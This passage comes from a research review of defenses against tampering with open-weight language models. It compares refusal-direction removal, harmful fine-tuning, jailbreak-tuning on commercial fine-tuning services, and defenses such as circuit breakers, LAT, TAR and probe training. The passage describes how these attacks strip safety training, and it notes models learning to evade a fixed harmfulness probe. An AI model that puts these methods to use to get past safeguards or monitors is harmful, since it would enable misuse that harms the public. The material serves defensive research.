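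| Version | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

ReFAT did far better than the other methods when the researchers removed the refusal direction, the attack its training simulates. Its attack success rate was also far below the original model's on Mistral 7B (21.1% against 85.6%) and Gemma 7B (18.8% against 92.8%). Some GCG prompts still worked, often by pushing the model into Italian or heavy slang, whereas ReFAT computed the direction from plain English requests.

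The R2D2 results are a better test of carryover, because R2D2 trains only against prompts. They also include the unhardened copies that the 2024 fine-tuning comparison lacked. On Llama-3, R2D2 was only 6.9 points better than refusal training when the refusal direction was removed. On Mistral the gap was 25.4 points, with attacks succeeding 44.6% of the time against R2D2 and 70.0% against refusal training. Training against prompts therefore gave partial protection against this kind of tampering.

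Later tests of ReFAT were much less favorable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied it to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using its published settings, and measured harm with a StrongREJECT classifier. After the basic form of abliteration, the ReFAT models had an average harm score of 0.64, worse than the 0.46 for the unhardened models.

Recomputing the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed DeepRefusal, a similar method that computes the direction once and then removes it at random layers and token positions during training. An attack that removed the direction from their trained Llama-3 model succeeded for 0.2% of requests, compared with 75.8% when they recomputed the direction during training. They found the recomputed direction unstable. The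 fixed direction worked less well on Llama-2, where the attack still succeeded 36.9% of the time.

### How LAT reshapes refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in a direction worth removing, although it disturbs activations in many directions and might be expected to spread refusal out. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with two further-trained copies, one trained with an earlier, untargeted form of LAT and the other with disturbed input embeddings.

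They measured how the activations differed within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation in those differences. The first two directions together accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding-trained model. The second direction alone accounted for about 20% in the LAT model but only about 5% in each of the other two.

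They then removed a refusal direction from each model's activations and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They tried each model's own direction and directions from other models. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, so higher is safer.

| Model under attack | Own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
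| Embedding training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues concluded that LAT made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction. The figures only weakly support this, because the 3.5-point gap between the LAT model and the original is small enough to be chance. The evidence is clearer that the LAT model's direction is more useful to an attacker, since using it on the original model roughly halved the refusals that were left.

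The LAT model also refused more often than the original when the same direction was removed from both. LAT seems to have made refusal somewhat more robust while making its main direction easier to find, and the two effects roughly cancel when an attacker removes the model's own direction. The embedding-trained model refused most often when each model's own direction was removed, but its refusal rate dropped from 38.1% to 13.7% when the attacker used the LAT model's direction instead. Much of its apparent resistance therefore came from the attacker's poor estimate of the direction.

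The study covers one small model and one form of LAT. Tests of the later, targeted form on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also found little benefit. Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45.0%, compared with 53.3% for the original model, and Xie and colleagues measured 91.0%, compared with 92.5%.

Other researchers have deliberately tried to spread refusal over more directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can do this and weaken the attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after abliteration, while the same edit lowered ordinary models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points. However, none of the models trained on extended refusals stayed fully coherent after the edit.

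### Circuit breakers under abliteration

Xie and colleagues also tested circuit breakers (RR). They removed either the hardened model's own refusal direction or the original chat model's. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with models given ordinary refusal training for comparison.

| Base model | Original | Refusal training, own direction | Refusal training, original's direction | RR, own direction | RR, original's direction |
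|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 70.8 | 1.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 20.7 | 66.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 39.5 | 27.8 |

In the test by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning had left RR with a higher attack success rate than the original Llama-3. RR's jailbreak resistance carried over better to weight editing, where removing its own refusal direction achieved almost nothing. Removing the original model's direction worked much better than removing its own, which suggests that RR had partly hidden the refusal direction from an attacker who looked for it in the hardened model. On Llama-2, the hardened model's own direction was far more effective than the original's.

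An attacker can usually try both directions, because the original weights are often public too. The better of the two gives success rates of 48.0%, 66.0% and 39.5%. RR still passes the first test of protection, since each rate is well below the original model's. On Llama-2, however, RR's rate is only 7.3 points below the rate for ordinary refusal training, so much of the benefit there may come from extra safety data.

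Brugere and colleagues found a smaller benefit across their eight models. After basic abliteration, RR models had an average harm score of 0.28, compared with 0.46 for unhardened models. Heretic, a public program that automatically searches for the most effective edit, raised the scores to 0.57 for RR models and 0.82 for unhardened ones. RR's scores on Mistral were low partly because at least 38% of the responses were incoherent.

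On Qwen2.5-7B, RR made no difference to basic abliteration, and the hardened and unhardened models both scored 0.80. It made no difference to prefilling either, so the training had probably failed to harden this model at all. *HARC* had reported a similar problem with the standard recipe on Qwen. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings, RR's overall score, which combines safety, answer quality and MMLU, rose from 0.46 to 0.76. The average over eight models therefore understates how well properly tuned circuit breakers can resist these attacks.

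Most of the attacks were also weak because they read the direction only at the last token of the prompt, while Arditi and colleagues had compared several positions. When Brugere and colleagues added that search on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst harm score from abliteration against RR rose from 0.29 to 0.78, almost the same as the unhardened model's 0.80. Xie and colleagues say they followed the original method, including the search over positions, so the difference between 1.2% on the larger Llama-3 and RR's near-total failure on Llama-3.2-1B may come from the models or their training.

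### Training against probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes to train harmful models to be safe. It started with two models that complied with harmful requests, an abliterated Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an early Mistral chat model. At each step the model wrote answers, the probe scored its activations, and training moved them toward what the probe classifies as harmless. A separate loss term limited changes to the model's predictions on harmless text.

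The probe has to change along with the model. With a fixed probe, the models learned to move their activations past the probe's boundary while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after every step made the models much less harmful. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests for models trained with updated probes, either one linear probe or a set of 16 non-linear ones.

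| Model | GCG | Prefilling | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3, one probe | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3, 16 probes | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Mistral, one probe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Abliteration with Heretic raised the ordinary Llama-3's score by 0.67, but changed the probe-trained models' scores by between −0.03 and +0.07. The result depended on how the researchers updated the probes. When they trained new probes from scratch at each step, abliteration raised the scores of three of the four resulting models by 0.18 to 0.22.

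The researchers warn that their prompt attacks cannot establish security because they did not adapt the attacks to the defense. GCG was also a weak test. On the abliterated Llama-3, before any probe training, the harm score was 0.76 for plain requests but 0.34 under GCG, so a low score under GCG does not necessarily mean the model resisted the attack.

The low scores after abliteration have a similar limitation. At most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. More often, the models reinterpreted the request (one treated a question about bombs as a question about cooking), gave useless answers or produced broken text. Heretic chooses its edit by counting refusals, and there were almost none to count or remove. An attacker might do better by searching for edits that make the answers more harmful, but the researchers did not try this.

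### Resistance to the edit and to fine-tuning

Resistance to abliteration is the clearest case so far of training against jailbreak prompts also protecting a model against tampering. R2D2 on Mistral and circuit breakers on Llama-3 both resisted the standard abliteration attack much better than refusal training did, even though neither method was designed to resist weight edits. But the benefit varies widely between models, and an attacker with a better estimate of the refusal direction can remove much of it.

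Fine-tuning largely erases these differences. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven hardened versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. One version used INSEP, a defense they had designed to stop abliteration. INSEP trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves the attacker with a poor estimate of what to remove. The table gives harm scores for some of the versions.

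| Version | Worst abliteration attack | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| INSEP | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| RR | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.79 |

LAT's score of zero after abliteration is misleading because the model also refused harmless requests. INSEP's results are more informative. It cut the harm from abliteration by more than 80%, but after fine-tuning its score was within 0.01 of the unhardened model's. All seven hardened models scored within 0.07 of the unhardened one, and four did worse than it. The researchers left fine-tuning out of their main evaluation because it did not distinguish the defenses. They tested one small model and reported only final scores, so they could have missed a defense that only slowed the attack. Hossain and colleagues include ReFAT, RR and LAT in their tests of fine-tuning attacks with tuned settings on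 a larger Llama-3 model.

Probe training shows an even sharper contrast. Its developers took the Llama-3 model they had trained with 16 probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations, which raised its harm score from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the ordinary Llama-3, which abliteration had defeated, only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training was a small update on top of an abliterated model and that further training easily overrode it. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the probe-trained model did modestly better, scoring 0.66 against the ordinary model's 0.86.

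Abliteration makes a fixed change based on an estimate of one direction, with no way to correct the estimate if it is wrong. Fine-tuning on harmful answers measures the error at every step and can change whatever still prevents the model from giving those answers. A model that resists abliteration is therefore protected from people who have only a list of requests and a free program, but they could get past that protection if they also had a small set of harmful answers and enough computing power for about a hundred training steps.

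## TamperBench: hardened models under tuned attacks

In most of the fine-tuning tests described so far, the researchers chose the attack settings in advance. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published at the 2026 KDD conference on data mining, lets the attacker search for settings that work on each model. It covers 21 open models, including versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with RR, LAT, ReFAT and contrastive representation learning (CRL).

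### Forty attempts at each attack

The benchmark has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on benign text from books, one updating all the weights and one using LoRA. Two more use the same two methods on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and another uses a French translation of that data. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful training examples also contain a jailbreak prompt or some other fixed text. The last optimizes a short sequence of input embeddings without changing the weights, as Schwinn and Geisler did against circuit breakers.

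TamperBench ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model. Each trial fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, then measured the copy's StrongREJECT score and MMLU-Pro accuracy. An optimization program used the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings, including the learning rate, the number of gradient steps (16 to 1,024) and the format of the training text. The eight fine-tuning attacks produced 320 fine-tuned copies of each model, or 6,720 in total.

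The search matters because the best learning rate differs between models. A rate that is too low barely changes the model in the steps available, and one that is too high ruins it. Hardening changes the weights and can shift the best rate, so an attack tuned on the original model might fail on the hardened copy even if the protection isn't lasting. Tuning the attack separately for each model makes it more likely that any remaining difference between them comes from the hardening. The search is also realistic, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can try as many settings as their computing resources allow.

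TamperBench does not tune the embedding attack, because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. It instead uses fixed settings that had worked well for Schwinn and Geisler. In an earlier version of the paper, this attack raised harm only mildly for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Because the attack was not tuned, this result is weaker evidence of resistance than a low score after 40 trials would be.

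Even the tuned results are lower bounds on attack strength. The program searched for the highest StrongREJECT score without considering general ability, and the researchers removed badly damaged models afterwards. The program may have used many of its 40 trials on settings that damaged the model too much to count. A search that considered both measures could have found stronger attacks.

### The limit on lost ability

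From each set of 40 trials, the researchers discarded any that reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, some of the highest harm scores came from badly damaged models. In the earlier version, the most harmful full fine-tuning attack on the ReFAT model lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to 0%. In the later version, Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points under the same kind of attack.

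StrongREJECT does not reliably detect this damage because it does not check whether an answer is correct. A model that has lost most of its knowledge can still write a confident list of steps.

The limit can also make a defense look stronger than it is against an attacker who would accept more damage to the model's general ability. When the researchers raised the limit from 10% to 20% in the earlier version, the CRL model's harm score rose by at least 0.1. Part of its apparent resistance therefore came from excluding attacks that did more than 10% damage, which some attackers might accept.

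MMLU-Pro seems to be a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. The researchers compared several tests across 48 combinations of model and attack. In 28 of them, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, and in at least 79% of those cases scores also fell on MT-Bench and on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions. The MMLU-Pro scores are noisy, though, because the researchers used only 140 questions. For a model that answers 44% correctly, as the original Llama-3 did, the standard error is about four percentage points, so chance probably determined whether some trials stayed within the limit.

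### Llama-3 with and without hardening

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the limit. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), an announcement of the results, calls the models leading and popular, but the largest had only 8 billion parameters. The finding still covers all the hardened versions of Llama-3, so an attacker who can try every method and choose the best can defeat each of them.

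Hardening did not block every attack, but average scores show whether it blocked some. The table compares the CRL model with the unhardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two models scored the answers: a general language model following the StrongREJECT instructions and a smaller model trained to reproduce those scores. The last two rows come from the earlier version of the paper.

| StrongREJECT score | Unhardened | CRL | Difference |
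|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning, average | 0.35 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Malicious attacks, average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Malicious attacks, average, smaller grader | 0.76 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Malicious attacks, average, earlier version | 0.77 | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| Worst attack, earlier version | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

After benign fine-tuning, the CRL model's score was about a quarter lower than the unhardened model's. CRL's training included no fine-tuning attacks, so this is a case of partial carryover. Che and colleagues likewise found that models that resisted jailbreak prompts better tended to withstand benign fine-tuning better. But the averages don't show how much of the gap existed before fine-tuning, and a hardened model may have started lower.

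Both benign scores are probably too high for ordinary customization. The search selected the settings that weakened refusals the most, whereas a developer fine-tuning on harmless data picks settings that make the model good at its task. However, the experiment used only text from books. O'Brien and colleagues found that longer training on Wikipedia articles undid RR's suppression of biology knowledge, so the CRL model's advantage might not last either.

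Under malicious attacks, the advantage was zero with the main grader and 0.06 with the smaller one. The 0.06 could be noise, because each score is the best of 40 trials and so depends partly on luck.

For RR, LAT and ReFAT, the clearest evidence is how often the models still refused harmful requests after the malicious attacks. The unhardened model refused 10% of them, and the four hardened models refused between about 9% and 13%. LAT and ReFAT train a model to refuse, so the refusal rate directly measures their intended effect, and almost none of that effect remained.

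RR and CRL are meant to make harmful answers fall apart when refusal fails, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show that they have stopped working. The StrongREJECT formula helps to settle this for CRL. After malicious attacks, the unhardened model's answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for how specific they were and 4.75 for how convincing. Rescaling those ratings to run from 0 to 1 and applying the refusal rate gives

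0.90 × (0.955 + 0.938) / 2 ≈ 0.85,

which matches the reported score. The CRL model reached the same score while refusing 9% to 13% of requests. Its other answers must therefore have averaged at least about 0.93 for quality, compared with 0.95 for the unhardened model. Fine-tuning had not only removed the refusals but also restored fluent, detailed answers.

Even Meta's original safety training made little difference after malicious attacks. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which had none of that training, refused 10% of requests, the same as the chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the smaller grader, the chat version was slightly more harmful, at 0.76 compared with 0.73. The researchers attribute this to better answers, since the chat version keeps some of its skill at following instructions after an attack. The Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern. At 8 billion parameters, the chat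 version scored 0.69 and the base version 0.72, with almost equal refusal rates.

TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, did much better than the methods designed for prompts. With the smaller grader, it averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the unhardened model, and it still refused 38% of requests. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only 18%, while the other hardened versions in this comparison scored at least 40%. Some of that loss came from answers the TAR model wrote out without giving the letter, which the automatic scoring counted as wrong. When a language model graded the answers instead, accuracy rose to 24%. The remaining gap means an attacker who breaks TAR gets a less capable model.

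### How CRL's early advantage disappeared

The earlier version of the TamperBench paper, which calls CRL "Triplet", suggested that CRL might be the most robust of the defenses tested. The CRL model's average under malicious attacks was 0.25 below the unhardened model's, with little loss of general ability. A later result removed this advantage. The team had no obvious reason to report that result, since Samuel Simko, first author of the CRL paper, is also an author of TamperBench.

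Between the two versions, the researchers made the attacks stronger. Plain harmful fine-tuning with LoRA went from 64 harmful examples to 1,350. The harmful share of the jailbreak-tuning data went from 2% to 100%, because someone with the weights doesn't need to hide harmful examples from a provider. The search also allowed longer attacks and tried different text formats. The unhardened model's average rose from 0.77 to 0.85, while the CRL model's rose from 0.52 to 0.85.

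The paper doesn't test which change mattered most. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an unhardened model, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best LoRA result from about 0.63 to 0.70. Adding other optimizers to the search made no difference. More data therefore helps an attacker somewhat even against an unhardened model, but the CRL model's score rose several times as much.

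CRL may have protected the model against weaker attacks but not stronger ones. This would explain why the most damaging attack in the earlier version already scored almost as high on the CRL model (0.87) as on the original (0.88). Because CRL made several attacks fail, an attacker might have needed more attempts to find one that worked. With enough harmful data, most attacks worked on both the original model and the hardened one.

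### Fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts

Three of TamperBench's nine attacks come from *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds the same jailbreak prompt to every harmful request in the training data, so the model learns to comply whenever that prompt is present. The attacker then adds the prompt to harmful requests when using the finished model.

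The added text does not have to work as a jailbreak prompt. Some versions used prompts that put the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to refuse. Others asked for answers in a cipher or an uncommon language, which safety training may not cover well. The researchers also tried harmless style instructions and trigger phrases with no relevant meaning.

They tested these methods on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models through fine-tuning services run by those companies or by cloud providers. Most tests used 100 harmful examples mixed with 4,900 harmless ones. Prompts that appealed to helpfulness gave the highest StrongREJECT score on nearly every model, at 0.8 or more. Without fine-tuning, several strong jailbreak prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

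GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after plain harmful fine-tuning and at least 0.7 when the training data also included a style instruction. The same instruction does not get past a model's refusals when used as a prompt. But trigger phrases and style instructions did not consistently strengthen attacks on the open Llama and Qwen models, and the researchers say they do not know why the added text works as well as it does.

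The attacked models mostly kept their general ability. On a sample of 570 MMLU questions, three OpenAI models scored close to their original levels after jailbreak-tuning, though GPT-4.1 mini did worse after any kind of fine-tuning. Ciphers and uncommon languages were less useful to an attacker because models that complied often gave poor answers.

### Stronger prompts and stronger fine-tuning attacks

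Murphy and colleagues scored each jailbreak twice, first as a prompt on the original model and then as part of jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to produce more harmful fine-tuned models. The correlation remained when they left out jailbreaks that had scored zero as prompts. They caution that they had few data points, particularly for prompts that worked well on their own.

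They suggest that developers could use this link for defense by finding the strongest prompts with little effort and then training the model to resist them. A prompt that no longer works might also be less useful in an attacker's training data. This is the most direct argument so far for expecting prompt hardening to help against harmful fine-tuning.

The correlation does not show that it would. It compares different jailbreaks on the same model, but the defense depends on what happens when one jailbreak becomes weaker on a hardened copy of that model. Some other property could make certain prompts both better jailbreaks and easier for a model to learn from. An attacker can also switch to text that never worked as a jailbreak, such as the style instruction that doubled GPT-4o's score, and a developer hardening a model against known jailbreaks would have no reason to train on such text.

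TamperBench comes closer to testing the idea, because three of its malicious attacks use jailbreak-tuning. If CRL's resistance to prompts had made those attacks much weaker, its average score under malicious attacks should have been lower than the unhardened model's. With the main grader, the two averages were equal. Resistance to prompts could still help against smaller attacks, which the later version of TamperBench mostly left out when comparing hardened models.

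Another experiment by Murphy and colleagues suggests that the choice of prompt matters most when the attack is small. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on sets of 5,000 examples, of which between 10 and 100 were harmful, and varied the learning rate and the length of training. The kind of added text made little difference at the weakest settings, where the models were all similarly safe, or at the strongest, where they were all similarly harmful. In between, the prompts that appealed to helpfulness worked best. Blocking a particular prompt might therefore force an attacker to use some extra data or training, but it would not help against one who can use more of both.

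### Commercial fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning can also screen the training data, so it does not have to rely on hardening alone to stop an attack. OpenAI screened the data, as did Amazon, whose cloud service the researchers used to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku. Google's Vertex AI did not. The screening rejected some datasets but did not prevent jailbreak-tuning on any of the models. Jobs cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. For GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest model open to fine-tuning, the researchers needed ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total.

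In several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more vulnerable than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning on harmful examples only, instead of a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, raised harm by about 50 percentage points for the older model but by only 10 to 20 for the newer one, which the mixture had already brought close to the maximum.

This trend is based on a few models, and part of it may reflect greater ability rather than weaker safeguards. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more detailed and convincing answers, which more capable models write more easily. TamperBench shows this effect in open models. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 0.76 and the 8-billion version scored 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). A rising score is still bad for a provider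 because the attacker gets more useful answers either way.

More recent tests of hosted models have used jailbreak prompts. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group whose staff worked on both jailbreak-tuning and TamperBench, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

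Those results show that some companies have made prompt attacks much harder than others have, but they provide no evidence about how much harmful fine-tuning the models would withstand. A hosted model's safeguards can also include filters outside the model, which would be absent if someone obtained the weights. OpenAI has decided to wind down its fine-tuning platform, which will remove that route for its customers whether or not its models become harder to fine-tune.

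### Defenses under a smaller attack budget

TamperBench also tests a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 gradient steps on data that was 2% harmful. With the main experiments' batch size of 16, the model would train on about 1,000 examples, roughly 20 of them harmful. The longest attacks in the main search processed about 16,000 examples, counting repeats, and the malicious attacks used only harmful examples.

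Two defenses, Booster and a variant of TAR, did reduce harm from this weaker attack after the researchers tuned each one's settings over 30 trials. Booster adds a term to safety training that limits how much a single simulated step of harmful fine-tuning can improve the model's harmful answers. The TAR variant also simulates one attack step, whereas the original TAR simulates 64. Both methods were built to resist fine-tuning, not jailbreak prompts, so their success does not show that RR, LAT, ReFAT or CRL would help against an equally limited attacker.

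The tuning also favored the defender. The researchers first found the best weak attack on an undefended model, then searched for defense settings that lowered the harm from that attack. In the main experiments, by contrast, the defense is fixed and the attacker adapts to it. An attacker who searched again after seeing the defended model might do better even within 64 steps.

TamperBench's checks of its own defense implementations suggest the same thing. A LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B reached a StrongREJECT score of only 0.18 without a defense, and Booster lowered it to 0.03. The five attacks from TAR's own paper brought the undefended model to an average of 0.760, and TamperBench's version of the original TAR lowered that only to 0.717. The two checks used different models and methods, so they are not a controlled comparison of attack strength.

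Some attackers have only a small training budget, because a fine-tuning service can cap the size of a dataset, reject files with too many harmful examples and limit the number of training steps. Someone with a copy of the weights faces none of those limits and can keep training until the defense fails. Testing prompt-hardened models at several training budgets, and retuning the attack for each, would show whether CRL's early advantage is useful to a fine-tuning service.

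## Training against fine-tuning directly

R2D2, LAT, RR and CRL do not include fine-tuning attacks in training, but three other methods target fine-tuning directly. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, Vaccine disturbs the model's activations much as fine-tuning would, and SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. With these methods, we can also ask whether a model that resists fine-tuning resists jailbreak prompts.

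### How TAR simulates an attack

Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker holds the weights and can fine-tune for a limited number of steps, such as 500. TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. To suppress dangerous knowledge, they used one called Random Mapping, which pushes the activations for each token of dangerous text toward a fixed random vector.

The main phase makes this safeguard harder to remove. In each round, the algorithm copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then uses data held back from the attack to measure how unsafe the copy has become, and calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it safer. It applies that change to the original weights and discards the copy. The researchers ran 750 rounds for the dangerous-knowledge safeguard and 100 for the refusal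 safeguard.

In symbols, TAR looks for

min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is high when the attacked model is unsafe. L_retain keeps the model useful by combining the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the activations on that text. The two λ values balance safety against usefulness.

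The difficulty is calculating how a change to the starting weights would affect safety 64 steps later. If the attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is the change the attack makes, the exact gradient is

(I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ′).

I is the identity matrix, and ∂Δ/∂θ describes how changing the starting weights would change the attack. Computing ∂Δ/∂θ requires second derivatives through all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR uses a first-order approximation that omits ∂Δ/∂θ and applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the starting weights. The update therefore doesn't account for how the attack would change with the starting weights, although the defender wants to cause that change.

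The choice of L_TR also made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to keep the attacker's loss high, the loss jumped in the first few simulated steps and then fell back. Maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacked model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens, worked better and eventually kept the attacker's loss high through all 64 steps. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

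Across 26 attacks on the biology version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR, WMDP accuracy rose from 28.1% to an average of 35.2%. With RMU, it rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR's protection depended on which attacks were used in training. Attacks that combined dangerous and harmless text in sequence brought accuracy to 58.7% when they were left out of training, but only 29.7% when they were included.

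### The cost in general ability

TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the suppressed knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and computer-security versions. A developer can preserve more of this accuracy by accepting weaker protection. When Tamirisa and colleagues reduced λ_TR for the biology version from 4 to 1, MMLU accuracy rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, and average WMDP accuracy after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

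The damage looks much worse on tests that require written answers. Qi, Wei and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two released TAR models for biology. The harmless data for the first release accidentally included a lot of the biology text that the model was supposed to forget, so Tamirisa and colleagues removed that text and trained the second. Scores in the table are percentages, except MT-Bench, which is out of 10. The last two rows show how often each model complied with general harmful requests.

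| Test | Original | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Both TAR models often wrote nonsense on the mathematics and programming tests. This mostly did not show up on MMLU because its questions are multiple-choice. Che and colleagues had measured an MT-Bench score of only 1.2 for a TAR model, so the size of the loss in capability may also depend on how the models are tested.

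The first release's low WMDP score was also misleading. When Qi, Wei and colleagues asked the model the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and graded its written answers, its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. The second release no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

TAR also made both models more likely to answer harmful requests unrelated to biology. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that TAR undid some of the models' original refusal training, as benign fine-tuning can.

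Customers can still fine-tune a TAR model for some purposes. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology version on economics text, its accuracy on economics questions rose by five points, while its WMDP accuracy rose by only two. They warn that a customer whose data happens to include material on the suppressed subject could end up with a much less capable model.

### How durable TAR is

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of the original paper's 1,000-step attacks on the biology model, using the original code and running each attack five times with the training examples in a different order. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% for all three attacks, not far below the original model's 70%. An attacker who repeated an attack a few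 times and kept the best result would therefore have defeated the defense.

RepNoise had the same problem. At two of the learning rates its developers had tested, the most successful of five reshuffled attacks made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Some attacks on TAR began with extremely large gradients, and the researchers suspect that these attacks failed because the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. When they started the attack more gently, it succeeded consistently. They also restored much of the biology knowledge by fine-tuning only on the data that TAR had used to preserve general ability, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

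In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the examples mattered. They traced the original result to a software library fault that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had included only orderings already used in TAR's training. With the fault corrected, TAR gave consistent results against nearly all attacks only up to 500 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, down from as many as 5,000 in the original.

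The narrower claim still depends on the kind of attack. Both teams found that LoRA attacks could get past TAR, but only two of the 26 attacks on the biology model used LoRA, so those two had little effect on the average. The 500-step tests also left out the gentler start that made the longer attacks reliable.

### Vaccine

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) presents a defense for companies that sell fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's activations on requests it has learned to refuse, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. The defense trains the model to keep giving safe answers when its activations shift.

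Its objective closely resembles that of LAT:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ; ε).

L is the loss on safe answers, ε is a disturbance added to the activations in every layer, and ρ limits its overall size. Unlike targeted LAT, which aims for a particular harmful answer, Vaccine only looks for a disturbance that makes the safe answer less likely, and finds it with a single formula. For layer l,

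ε_l = ρ · ∇_l L / ‖∇L‖,

where ∇_l L is the gradient with respect to that layer's activations and ∇L combines the gradients for all layers. Each training step therefore needs one pass to find the disturbance and another to update the weights, which doubles the training time.

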